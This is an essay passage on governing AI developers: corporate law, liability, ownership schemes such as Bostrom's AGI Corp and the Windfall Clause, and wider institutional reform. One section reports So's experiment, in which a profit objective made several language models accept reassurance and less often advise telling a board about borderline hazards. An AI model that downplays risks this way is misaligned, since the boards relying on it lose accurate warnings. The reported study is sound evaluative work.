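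Workers got very little protection. In 97 per cent of the sales, the directors obtained no limit on the buyer's freedom to fire people. In about two-thirds of the agreements, the buyer promised to maintain the pay and benefits of the workers it kept, but typically for only a year. And 94 per cent of the agreements expressly prevented employees and other outsiders from enforcing any promise made for their benefit. Suppliers and creditors received no protections.

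Local communities did little better. Summarising an earlier draft that covered 105 sales, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2020) report that a very small minority of buyers pledged to keep the headquarters in place or to continue some local investment or philanthropy. The pledges were vague, and the communities could not enforce them. When Heinz was sold, for example, the documents sent to shareholders called Pittsburgh the "global home" of the brand, but two months after the sale the company announced that it would cut 600 jobs, 350 of them in Pittsburgh.

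Directors did not become more protective of stakeholders after many chief executives publicly promised to serve them all. *Stakeholder Capitalism in the Time of COVID* examined all 122 acquisitions of listed companies for $1 billion or more announced between April 2020 and March 2022, soon after those promises. It found that these deals brought large gains for shareholders and private benefits for corporate leaders, who again failed to look after other stakeholders.

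Bebchuk and colleagues think incentives explain the results better than the other possibilities they considered: that directors were unsure what the statutes allowed, felt bound by Delaware's rule on seeking the best price, needed shareholders' approval, or had absorbed the habit of putting shareholders first. Executives and directors own shares and gain from a higher price, while a promise to keep workers on might lower the price and brings the directors nothing once they have left. The published article, *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2022), concludes that even people who care deeply about stakeholders should not rely on directors' discretion to protect them.

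The study is strong evidence about ordinary companies. It has no comparison group of sales in states without such laws, but this matters less than usual because 97 per cent of the agreements contain no limit on firing, so the laws can hardly have done much for job security. Applying the result to AI developers takes more care. Constituency statutes let directors consider people other than shareholders, whereas a PBC's directors must do so. The founders of Anthropic and OpenAI also chose a mission, while the directors in the study mostly inherited a statute they had never asked for. And a director who is selling a company may behave worse than one who expects to work with the same staff for years. The incentives still look similar, at least where the people who decide hold shares and the people who bear the risk do not.

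### What binding law could add

The simplest legal remedy is to make companies pay for the harm they do. If the company in the worked example had to compensate outsiders for their loss of 150, the policy would cost it 50 and the bidder would have no reason to bid. Hart and Zingales agree that if governments priced every harm correctly, companies could pursue share value without damaging anyone.

Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose releasing a model would earn a company 100 but carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing 1,000,000 in damage. The expected damage is 1,000, far more than the gain, so the release is a bad idea. But if the company's assets are 5,000, its own expected loss is only 5, and its shareholders gain on average from the release. Insurance could cover part of the gap if the law required it and an insurer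 would sell it.

People who worry about catastrophes therefore prefer rules that apply before harm occurs. Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission to train or release certain models. Mandatory audits would let outsiders check whether the developer keeps its safety commitments. A ban would prohibit some systems entirely, so that nobody could gain by being the least careful.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks, wants the US government to test the most powerful models before release. In *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, compared this with aviation, medicines and nuclear power. Anthropic had recently decided not to release its Mythos model widely because of what it could do in cyberattacks. The institute took this as a warning because only Anthropic's own choice had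 kept the model back, though supporters of mission-led companies can point to the decision as a success. Aguirre argued that no single company should have discretion over such decisions.

American states have so far mainly required disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims and covers developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can expose a company that breaks its safety commitments, but companies still set those commitments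 themselves.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. It has not become law. Reason magazine objected that November, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, that the ban would cover systems already in use. Setting the threshold is difficult because waiting for unmistakable superintelligence may be too late, and legislators would have to be able to defend any earlier threshold.

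Defenders of public control have reasons to trust governments more than companies with these decisions. People can vote out a government without owning shares. Officials do not usually receive a stake in the companies they supervise. Most importantly for amoral drift, a law binds every developer in the country. A company that voluntarily delays a model may lose customers to a rival, but if its rivals must delay too, its investors have much less reason to object.

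### Whether governments would do better

None of the buyout evidence compares directors with governments. Public control has no obvious advantage in protecting future generations, because they can't vote and politicians face elections every few years. Its advantage is clearer for people alive now who own no part of an AI company. A statute also stays in force until legislators repeal it, whereas a company's board can quickly change a safety policy.

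That permanence is a drawback when the technology changes quickly. Ball (2025) observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many rules identified frontier models by thresholds chosen before developers learned to build "reasoning" models, which get much of their ability from a later stage of training. Those thresholds would have missed some of the new models, although they were plainly at the frontier. A fixed threshold also eventually covers ordinary models from small companies. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, including its research practices and the systems it uses only internally.

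Industry may also capture the regulator. Only a few companies build frontier models. They understand the models better than any inspector does, and they can offer inspectors much higher salaries. At worst, the regulator would leave the companies' behaviour unchanged while reassuring the public that somebody was in charge, or would write rules that only large companies could afford to follow. Bebchuk and colleagues fear that corporate promises may create similar false comfort and weaken demand for protective laws. Anthropic is a partial counterexample, since Amodei has asked for a federal minimum standard, though a company that asks for regulation also hopes to influence its content.

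The risk of capture is therefore a reason to design a regulator carefully, and only sometimes a reason not to have one. A company that supervises itself has the same conflict of interest more directly. Rules that protect published audits, give the regulator its own technical staff and let outsiders challenge its decisions would make capture harder, though each takes money and time.

Rivalry between governments is more troubling. A state that sees advanced AI as a source of military power may press its developers to hurry, and it can apply pressure that no investor can. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. Governments can sign treaties and inspect one another's facilities, which companies cannot do on their own authority, but this helps only if governments are willing to do it.

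Some good conduct is also hard to write into law. Hart and Zingales give the example of treating workers with dignity. It is much easier to require by statute that developers run a security test before release than to require that engineers take an odd result seriously. Even under strict regulation, a developer's own purpose would influence many decisions that no inspector sees.

### Private inspectors with legal backing

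Ball proposes a middle course, because he doubts that a central government regulator could adapt quickly enough. A statute would let the government authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. That standard might cover protection against misuse, research on keeping models under control, and tests for national security risks. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims for damages when customers misused its models.

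Several certifiers could try different technical standards at the same time, all under government oversight. The certifiers could also pass safety information between developers who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, in which certifiers would attract developers by asking little of them. This danger is serious because developers who can choose their certifier have an obvious reason to prefer a lenient one.

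Amoral drift is a more basic problem for the scheme, because joining is voluntary. A developer will join if it expects the legal protection to save it more than the standard costs. If courts seldom hold developers responsible for what customers do, the protection is worth little and the least careful companies will stay out. If courts often hold them responsible, the protection is valuable, but people harmed by misuse lose a claim they would have had. Those people would be better off only if the heightened standard prevented enough harm to make up for the lost claim.

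Legislators could remove the first problem by making certification compulsory. That would amount to a licence with private inspectors, and it would meet many of the sceptics' objections. But the scheme would no longer have to compete with existing law, which is a feature Ball values. Developers who found the certifiers slow or incompetent could no longer leave the scheme.

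## The case for spreading ownership of AI companies more widely

Another way to bring AI companies closer to the public interest is to keep the profit motive but change who receives the profits. If the people affected by a company's decisions also own the company, they have a selfish reason to want good decisions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom started both main proposals of this kind. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes how people and governments around the world could invest in the companies that build AGI. According to the reference entry *Windfall Clause*, he was also the first to suggest that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits.

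### A company open to the world

Bostrom's fullest example is an American company he calls AGI Corp. Its shares trade on a stock exchange, and the governments and citizens of rival countries may buy them, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Every share earns part of the profits, but a class A share carries one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares, while the other classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. Founders could also receive class C shares. The numbers are illustrative. Bostrom would like many people to hold votes as well as rights to profits.

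The board would meet more often than most large companies' boards and have its own resources for checking on managers. Ideally, independent organisations with a duty to benefit all of humanity would own a significant part of the company, as the OpenAI Foundation owns part of OpenAI. If AGI Corp were a public benefit corporation, foreign governments that owned enough shares could also sue in American courts when it neglected its public purpose.

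The American government would keep its ordinary legal power over the company. It could ban an unsafe product, or stop work on more advanced models until the company met a safety standard. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or make foreigners sell their shares. Investors might not believe such a promise, so Bostrom suggests putting some data centres abroad. He also considers giving a group of countries cryptographic keys, so that American data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending approval.

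Bostrom also describes a version with several competing companies, and he does not choose between the two. Alphabet, Meta and many key chip suppliers were already listed companies in June 2025, so the industry was fairly close to the second version. This means he is partly arguing against change. He says he is not strongly committed to the model, but he wants people who favour nationalising AI to compare their plan with something close to the current arrangement.

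### Why not a government project?

Some American writers want a national project like the Manhattan Project. This would need a great deal of public money and take business away from the people who now run and finance AI companies. Open Global Investment can use private capital and gives those people a reason to cooperate. Bostrom thinks this makes it more practical, especially if AGI is only a few years away. Under Open Global Investment, either the company or the host government could also refuse to go ahead with a dangerous system.

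His main argument for including foreigners as shareholders is that American law protects property better than it protects international agreements. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war. But Congress cut Britain off with the McMahon Act in 1946, and Britain had to recreate the technology at great expense. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later statute, and the other country has no remedy in American courts. But a foreign shareholder can sue under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes.

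Bostrom acknowledges exceptions, including the laws under which the United States has frozen or seized foreigners' assets during national security crises. These exceptions matter a great deal because a government is most likely to want control of AGI Corp when the technology begins to look decisive for national security, which is also when courts have tended to defer most to governments.

International projects would include more people from the start. One model is CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments run together. Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from all over the world could protect its models from theft or work as fast as a company. Intelsat, the consortium that built a global satellite network, is closer to his own plan. Its member countries invested money, earned a return, and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use of the system. He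 concedes that other countries might prefer an Intelsat for AGI, because it would seem more legitimate and their profits would not go through the American tax system first.

None of these arrangements prevents a rival project. The Soviet Union and its allies set up their own satellite system in response to Intelsat, and Bostrom accepts that owning American shares would not currently persuade China to give up its AI programme. He hopes only that rivals who share in the gains would race somewhat less hard.

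### Who would own the shares

Bostrom supports his claim about inclusiveness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is about 0.89 for the world's wealth, and he guesses that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. When a fraction *p* of people share something equally and the rest have nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. An American national project would leave out 95.8 per cent of humanity, so it would score about 0.96 even if all Americans had equal stakes.

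This is a good argument against assuming that public ownership is always more equal, but it depends on comparing the world's shareholders with a single country. If the United States and the European Union ran a joint project and gave all their citizens equal stakes, about 10 per cent of humanity would have a stake and the coefficient would be 0.90, roughly the same as under Bostrom's plan. We also learn little about control from the comparison. If the founders of AGI Corp held 1 per cent of the shares as class C and everyone else held class A, the founders would have 1,000 votes for every 99 held by others, or 91 per cent of the total.

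Most people own no shares. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* points out that even in the United States, only a little over half of the population has some exposure to the stock market, and that this exposure is very unequal. Bostrom answers that poor people would have even less influence over an American government project or a privately held company. Charities, pension funds and governments could buy shares on their behalf, and taxes on the profits would pay for public services in many countries.

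The right to buy shares is worth less than it may seem, because the price of a share already reflects the profits that investors expect. A government that borrows money to buy AGI Corp shares at the market price makes its citizens richer only if AI turns out to be more profitable than investors expected. The purchase can still be useful as insurance, since the shares might rise in the same years that AI puts citizens out of work. But giving poor people a large part of the gains would require giving them shares or selling them shares below the market price, and current owners would bear the cost.

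Those owners include early investors, who gain most. One reader of Bostrom's paper reported turning down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion, to avoid adding to the risk of catastrophe. By August 2025 Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. The reader objected that Bostrom's plan would legitimise enormous rewards for people who had, in the reader's opinion, made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating gains from people who invested under the existing rules. Governments could still raise taxes on the very largest fortunes, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. His plan rules out only confiscatory tax rates, which leaves room for a lot of redistribution, but the amount would depend on politicians rather than on the ownership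 model.

### The Windfall Clause

People could benefit from AI companies' profits without owning shares. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away a rising proportion of any historically unprecedented profits. The clause measures profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so that ordinary economic growth does not trigger large payments.

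Their illustrative schedule works like an income tax. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world product, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of it, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars):

| Part of the profit | Rate | Amount owed |
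|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Next $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| Last $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Whole $5,000 billion | 9.8% on average | $488.12 billion |

The company would keep about nine-tenths of its profit before tax. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 per cent of world economic output, too little for it to have owed anything.

A company might sign because the promise would please the public, attract engineers who care about it, and make governments less inclined to seize its profits. The promise also has a low expected cost while a windfall is unlikely. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a company with a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. They discounted future payments by 10 per cent a year and put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million. Their assumptions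 seem to give a figure closer to $1 billion, but either sum is small for a company with a real prospect of earning trillions.

The low expected cost is also central to the legal argument. Delaware courts allow corporate gifts of a reasonable size, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a judge should assess the promise when the company makes it, before anyone knows whether it will cost anything. They compare the promise with the share options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later brought him more than $5 billion but were reasonable pay when the company was small.

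This advantage disappears as the windfall comes closer. A company that saw a 10 per cent chance of the same payments starting in ten years would face an expected cost of around $200 billion. Its directors would find this cost much harder to justify to shareholders, so the clause is easiest to sign while a windfall still seems remote.

A company that had signed the clause would also have a strong reason to get out of it. In a 2020 critique, later published as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI alignment researcher Jan Leike imagined a signatory with annual profits of $11 trillion and argued that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for a single year. Under the schedule above, with world product at $268 trillion, such a company would owe only about $1.7 trillion, so Leike's figure is too high for this version, but the company would still have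 reason to spend heavily on lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues share the worry and think careful drafting could close some loopholes, though they doubt the clause alone could restrain a company determined to break its word.

A tax would be harder to escape, and supporters of a clause accept that a tax might be better overall. But a clause requires persuading only the companies, not a political majority. The money from a clause could also go to people in any country, whereas a national tax mainly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it. It is still an open question who would divide the money between countries, and by what rule.

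The clause might also weaken the incentive to race, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) argues with a model of competing companies. Suppose the winner of a race would earn 100 and the loser nothing. If both have promised to give 20 of any such winnings to a cause that each values half as much as its own profit, the winner gets the equivalent of 90 and the loser 10. The gap falls from 100 to 80, so each has less reason to cut corners. The effect depends on the size of the promise and on whether rivals also sign. With the 9.8 per cent average in the worked example, the gap would fall by only about a tenth.

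### Would owners protect people who own nothing?

Shareholders in a widely owned company would still want returns. Bostrom replies that AGI would affect their lives in many ways besides dividends, so they would care about more than profit. This is true, but an example shows the argument's limits.

Suppose AGI Corp is worth $1 trillion and could increase its value by $100 billion by releasing a model without further testing. The release would create risks with an expected cost of $1 trillion, spread evenly over the world's 8 billion people, or $125 each. If everyone owned an equal stake, each person would gain $12.50 and lose $125, so even selfish owners would vote against the release. But a selfish owner with $2,000 in shares would gain $200 and lose $125, so she would vote for it, as would any other selfish owner with more than $1,250 in shares. With ownership as unequal as it is today,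 people with stakes that large would hold most of the votes, while people with no shares would lose $125 each and have no vote.

The owner in this example bears the same risk as everyone else, but her shares give her no reason to count the risk to other people. Spreading ownership more widely helps because fewer people then have stakes large enough to make the release worthwhile for them. However, selfish voters would reject the release only if ownership were nearly equal.

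Even equal ownership would not protect future people. Suppose the release would cost people alive today only $50 billion and future generations $1 trillion. Each living person would gain $12.50 and lose $6.25, so a company owned equally by everyone alive could approve the release unanimously.

Owners may care about other people, but Hart and Zingales argue that this concern protects a company better in a shareholder vote than in a takeover bid. AGI Corp would therefore need strong takeover defences as well as many owners.

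The Windfall Clause does not solve this problem either. O'Keefe and colleagues object to a few companies keeping the windfall partly because humanity will have borne the risk of developing the technology. The clause would compensate people for some of that risk if development went well, but there would be no profits to share if it ended in a catastrophe that destroyed the company.

Both proposals could make regulation harder. Bostrom wants political and economic elites to own shares so that they will defend the company against confiscation, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect people who hope for windfall payments to discourage governments from interfering. The same people would have a reason to resist a costly safety rule. A legislator with AGI Corp shares in her pension would lose money by voting to delay its next model, so the host government's veto would be less independent of the company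 than Bostrom's plan requires.

Bostrom's organisations for the benefit of humanity could represent non-owners and future people if they had enough votes. Class C shares amounting to 1 per cent of the company would give them the same control as the founders in the earlier example. But the public would then rely on the people who run those organisations, much as it relies on the trustees of a mission-led company, and it would matter less who owned the other 99 per cent.

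## The case for reforming investors, governments and other institutions as well

Even a frontier developer with capable trustees, many small owners and a sincere concern for the long term would depend on investors who expect a return, customers who use its models for their own purposes, and governments that decide what it may build. Institutional reformers expect these outsiders to pressure the developer to serve their own aims. Even if the developer resisted, its customers could use its models to pursue harmful goals more efficiently, and scrupulous customers could lose business to unscrupulous competitors.

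Edelman and colleagues propose full-stack alignment, which means simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions that shape them with what people value. The "stack" is the series of layers between a person and the wider economy, including the AI system the person uses, the company that runs it, the market that finances the company and the state that regulates it. Each layer can distort the aims of the one below, as when a person's wish for connection becomes a revenue target. People may also have no way to express a goal they share. For example, if politicians judge schools by test scores, voters end up arguing about how to raise the scores, and few get to ask for schools that develop creative or well-rounded citizens. Elections and regulation may also take years to correct a mistake.

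Their remedy starts with better information about what people value. A record of someone's choices does not show the reasons for them. For example, a woman who puts her career before her family may be ambitious or under pressure. Written principles can include reasons, but people often fill them with political slogans. Edelman and colleagues describe a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone who first wants ChatGPT to quote the Bible may decide on reflection that the girl most needs to talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their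 own value did not win.

This is encouraging for deciding how a chatbot should talk, but a company that knows what its users value may still earn more by ignoring it. Edelman and colleagues would also change how companies get paid. An intermediary could bargain with an AI company on behalf of thousands of users, and pay the company according to how much the users' lives improved by their own standards. The company would then have less reason to hold people's attention when doing so doesn't help them. The scheme needs a measure of improvement that the company cannot manipulate, and nobody has one yet.

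### Whether a customer's goal passes into its AI

The reformers' argument is stronger if an organisation's objective affects the AI systems it uses, whatever the developer intended. An experiment by So tested this directly. An instruction to maximise profitability made language models less likely to recommend telling a manufacturer's board about possible dangers. Eight models each reviewed three documents, reading each document 50 times under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 3,600 trials. One document reported a rising accident count, another a cluster of near misses on one shift, and the third an eye-irritation score for a bathroom cleaner that was on the border between two hazard classes.

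In the control condition, the models received a role and the company's policies but no overall objective. The second condition added the profit objective, and the third also listed the negative consequences of needless alarms and missed risks, including undetected hazards. A panel of three language models judged whether each review had simply accepted the company expert's reassurance. The profit objective alone raised the share that did so by 6.8 percentage points and lowered the share that recommended telling the board by 13.9 points. When the instructions also listed the consequences, the rise was 5.4 points and the fall was 8.4 points.

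More than 99 per cent of the models' written reasoning acknowledged the danger, but the profit objective changed how they argued about money. Without it, 56.0 per cent of the reasoning used a financial argument for raising the alarm, for example that an investigation costs less than a lawsuit. With it, that figure fell to 46.1 per cent, while the share that used financial arguments to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2 to 36.1 per cent. A model's written reasoning may not reveal what determined its answer, but the main result does not depend on that reasoning, since the effect was still 6.7 points when So hid it from the panel.

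A follow-up with four models in five other industries found a larger average effect of 12.0 points. The effect ranged from 5.8 points in healthcare to 20.0 in merger advice, though only the merger and telecom results were statistically significant on their own. In all these trials the models saw one document at a time, whereas a real company has other sources of information. The effect also appeared only in borderline cases. When the danger was obvious, such as an immediate fire-safety violation, every model raised the alarm.

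One could object that the models were only following instructions. In reply, So argues that the instructions also warned against missing serious risks, and that an equally forceful safety objective produced no similar shift. The second point is weak, because an obedient model would also be more lenient when told to pursue profit than when told to pursue safety. But the objection does little to reassure a board that relies on the model for warnings, since the board receives fewer of them either way.

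The differences between models fit less well with the case for reforming other institutions. The profit objective made OpenAI's o4-mini 20.7 points more lenient but had almost no effect on the models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. In a small preliminary test, making o4-mini reason for longer cut the effect from about 20 points to 3. Developers can apparently do a good deal to stop a customer's objective from biasing a model's judgement, so reforming developers would help even if their customers stayed the same. Newer models may behave differently.

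An effect of this size might matter little in one factory. In a paper on the Financial Stability Board's website, the Universal Owners Council warns that many minor uses of AI may rely on the same model, and that their combined effect can be serious even if each institution has assessed its own risk reasonably. If thousands of companies filtered their safety reports through the same lenient model, their boards would all miss the same kinds of warning.

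### Why institutions have needed people

People influence companies and states deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. They also have influence simply because these institutions cannot run without them, and Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this second kind may matter more.

A state needs tax revenue, so it benefits when its citizens earn a good living. It needs skilled workers and motivated soldiers, which gives it a reason to educate people and grant them rights. It also needs consent, because no government can force everybody to obey every law. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

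AI could weaken each of these needs. A state that taxed AI profits instead of wages would lose less by neglecting schools. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance could replace soldiers and police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. The government could also predict protests and break them up early, so it would need less consent. Citizens might still vote, but the government would risk less by ignoring the result.

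Competition can cause this without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a state that keeps people in charge of its weapons may fear a neighbour that does not. Expectations can speed up the process. If students think AI will soon do accountants' work, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will have another reason to automate.

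The best historical evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil. They depend less on taxing their citizens and have often been less responsive to them. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its economy still needs Norwegian workers. This suggests people should secure their rights while the state still depends on their taxes and work.

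The argument also complicates the case for sharing AI companies' profits. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone from the proceeds, households will depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. They call it "shifting the burden" when people solve an economic problem by relying more on a government that is becoming less accountable. Shares that people owned outright would be harder to take away than an annual payment, which is a reason to favour wide ownership over redistribution alone.

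*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such forecasts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A financial crash or a shortage of chips, for instance, could leave institutions dependent on people for much longer. Kulveit and colleagues also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest measuring the process first, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI revenue. But Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a rule the more money it costs them.

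### Earth alignment

Other reformers start from environmental concerns. In 2025, Owen Gaffney and colleagues proposed the Earth alignment principle in *Nature Sustainability*. According to the Beijer Institute's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* (2025), the principle sets three criteria. AI should speed up the move to sustainable production and consumption, or at least not obstruct it. People everywhere should have fair access to AI tools for sustainability, and power should not be concentrated. AI should also support social trust and reliable information.

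Gaffney and colleagues ask governments and the United Nations to label AI systems that clearly threaten the planet's stability as high or unacceptable risks, and to steer investment towards projects that protect it. Companies should report their environmental and social effects and include the principle in their risk assessments. Efficiency alone is not enough, because cheaper services can increase total use. Better delivery software, for example, may cut the emissions from each parcel but lead people to order many more.

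*What an Earth aligned economy now requires from AI hyperscalers* (Falk and Gaffney, 2026), a follow-up from the Exponential Roadmap Initiative, applies the principle to the large cloud companies. Falk and Gaffney report that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and that the International Energy Agency projected about 945 by 2030. They want cloud companies to match new demand with additional clean power in the same region, ideally hour by hour. They also want the companies to say when their emissions will start falling again, and to put climate solutions ahead of uses such as finding more oil. Falk and Gaffney consider voluntary leadership "no longer sufficient", though they disclose that several companies shaping the AI economy belong to their initiative or work with it.

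These demands are unusually practical because an outsider can check a power contract much more easily than a company's commitment to humanity. They still cover only part of the problem, because a data centre that runs entirely on wind power can train a dangerous model. *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health* (Creutzig, Denton and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats social, planetary and safety risks together. It proposes governing AI as a global commons and limiting agentic AI, meaning systems that act on their own.

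### Investors who own a slice of everything

Some very large funds already have a financial reason to care about the harm one company does to others. Universal Asset Owners' *Universal Owners* explains that a universal owner is an investor so large and diversified that it in effect owns a representative slice of the whole economy. Suppose such a fund owns 1 per cent of every listed company, and an AI developer could earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model that helps criminals, at a cost of $15 billion to other listed companies. A shareholder who owned only the developer would gain from the release, but the fund would gain $100 million and lose $150 million. It should therefore oppose the release even if its managers cared only about money.

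Universal Asset Owners' *Universal Ownership* describes how such funds press whole sectors to adopt better standards and lobby for policies, such as carbon pricing, that make companies pay for damage. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, has described itself as a universal owner. Climate alliances of investors and banks relied on similar reasoning, though several of the alliances have lost major members.

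The article argues that improving the whole system by 1 per cent is worth more to such a fund than improving any single company by 20 per cent. That is true only if the company makes up less than 5 per cent of the portfolio. Universal Asset Owners' *What a Universal Owner Actually Owns When It Owns AI* (2026) puts seven AI-exposed technology companies at roughly 35 per cent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, up from around 12 per cent a decade earlier. They average 5 per cent each, so for a fund that tracks the index, the two improvements are worth about the same. The larger these companies' share of the index, the more such a fund loses when a safety rule lowers their value.

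A universal owner can also gain when workers lose, because it owns shares in companies. If AI moved $100 billion a year from wages to profits without increasing output, a fund with 1 per cent of every company would have a claim on another $1 billion a year. The fund would therefore profit from the danger that most worries Kulveit and colleagues. A pension fund could count its members' lost wages against the gain, but its trustees may believe they should consider only returns.

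A fund that owns shares in every competing AI company might ease the race between them, since it gains little when one takes customers from another. But it would also gain if they all raised their prices, so competition authorities have reason to be wary. The fund also has limited power over any one company. Under the Delaware ruling in the Meta case, directors need not protect the rest of a shareholder's portfolio, so a fund that wants a developer to give up profit to benefit the fund's other holdings must persuade the board or win a vote.

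### Public bodies for future generations

Even an ideal universal owner would represent only people with money in the market today. *Longtermist institutional reform* (John and MacAskill, 2020) starts from the huge number of people who will live in later centuries, and traces governments' neglect of them to three kinds of cause. Politicians may not know a policy's long-term effects, may not care about them, or may work under rules that punish acting on them. Elected officials usually plan two to five years ahead, and voters reward benefits they can see before the next election. Voters may also reject a sacrifice now if they expect a later government to abandon the policy.

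Each cause calls for a different reform. A government research institute could supply the missing knowledge. The United States had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995, when Congress abolished it. One analysis found that its work on synthetic fuels helped to save about $60 billion. John and MacAskill would let new institutes set their own research agendas, to protect them from short-term electoral pressures.

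John and MacAskill also propose a futures assembly of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, who would serve for about two years and advise the government on behalf of future generations. Its members would not need to win elections or raise campaign money. No government has created one, but Ireland's temporary Citizens' Assembly led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. They also propose requiring posterity impact statements for legislation with effects beyond the usual two to four years. They think governments could introduce these three reforms right away. They also suggest a separate legislative house for future generations, but as an idea to explore over decades or centuries.

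Wales has tested part of this approach through its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, the first law of its kind in the world. The Act requires public bodies to pursue seven well-being goals and to meet present needs without compromising future generations' ability to meet theirs. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies, carries out research and can formally review their work.

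The Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, assessed the Act after ten years in *Fit for the Future?* (2026). Supporters credited the Act with new teams and decision-making processes that give more weight to the long term. The Auditor General for Wales agreed that it was influencing planning and daily decisions, but found that some public bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration. He concluded that the Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". The Commissioner, Derek Walker, said Wales was not on track to achieve the seven goals.

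Several witnesses also told the committee that it is hard to show the Act caused any particular decision. A council that plans further ahead may be responding to the Act, its own leaders or something else. The evidence that public bodies ignore the Act is easier to interpret, and the committee partly blamed weak enforcement for the problem. Public bodies still put short-term budget pressures ahead of long-term thinking, according to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026).

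The Commissioner's formal reviews hold public bodies to account, but an accounting rule prevents his office from saving up money to pay for them. The committee asked the government to fix this, and suggested that parliament itself should eventually appoint and fund the Commissioner. It also wants the next government to consider letting the Commissioner challenge public bodies in court. The Caerphilly Observer reported that Mick Antoniw, a committee member and former counsel general, warned that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise".

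The Welsh experience is therefore evidence that a law can get officials to discuss future generations, and weaker evidence that it changes what they do. The gap between discussion and action would probably be wider for AI, because the Act binds public bodies, which have much less to gain from ignoring it than a frontier developer would have from ignoring a similar law to release a profitable model.

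### Whether there is enough time

The main objection to reform on this scale is that it is too slow. The Welsh committee hopes the Act will be amended before the 2030 election, fifteen years after it passed. In July 2026, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales was still expecting a new government to set new well-being objectives (*Cymru Can The Long View*, 2026). Frontier developers, by contrast, release better models several times a year. If the greatest danger comes in the next few years, a campaign to reform pension funds and parliaments could distract from rules for the handful of companies that matter most.

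Reformers can reply that many of their proposals need no new constitution. A legislature could set up a research office or a citizens' assembly within a year or two. A hospital or ministry could test, as So did, whether a profit objective makes a model dismiss warnings, and refuse to buy a model that fails. Rerunning the whole main experiment would cost about $123, according to So.

Edelman and colleagues would also use AI to make institutions faster. In their example, a company plans a project that would displace many people, and its AI system obtains the permits before those people can respond. AI delegates with a detailed picture of what residents value could negotiate limits on the project in real time. But somebody would have to instruct these delegates, and a government that wanted the project might do so badly. So's results suggest that a single paragraph could make some models more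 lenient. Delegates that worked too fast for anyone to supervise would also remove people from another decision, which Kulveit and colleagues want to prevent.

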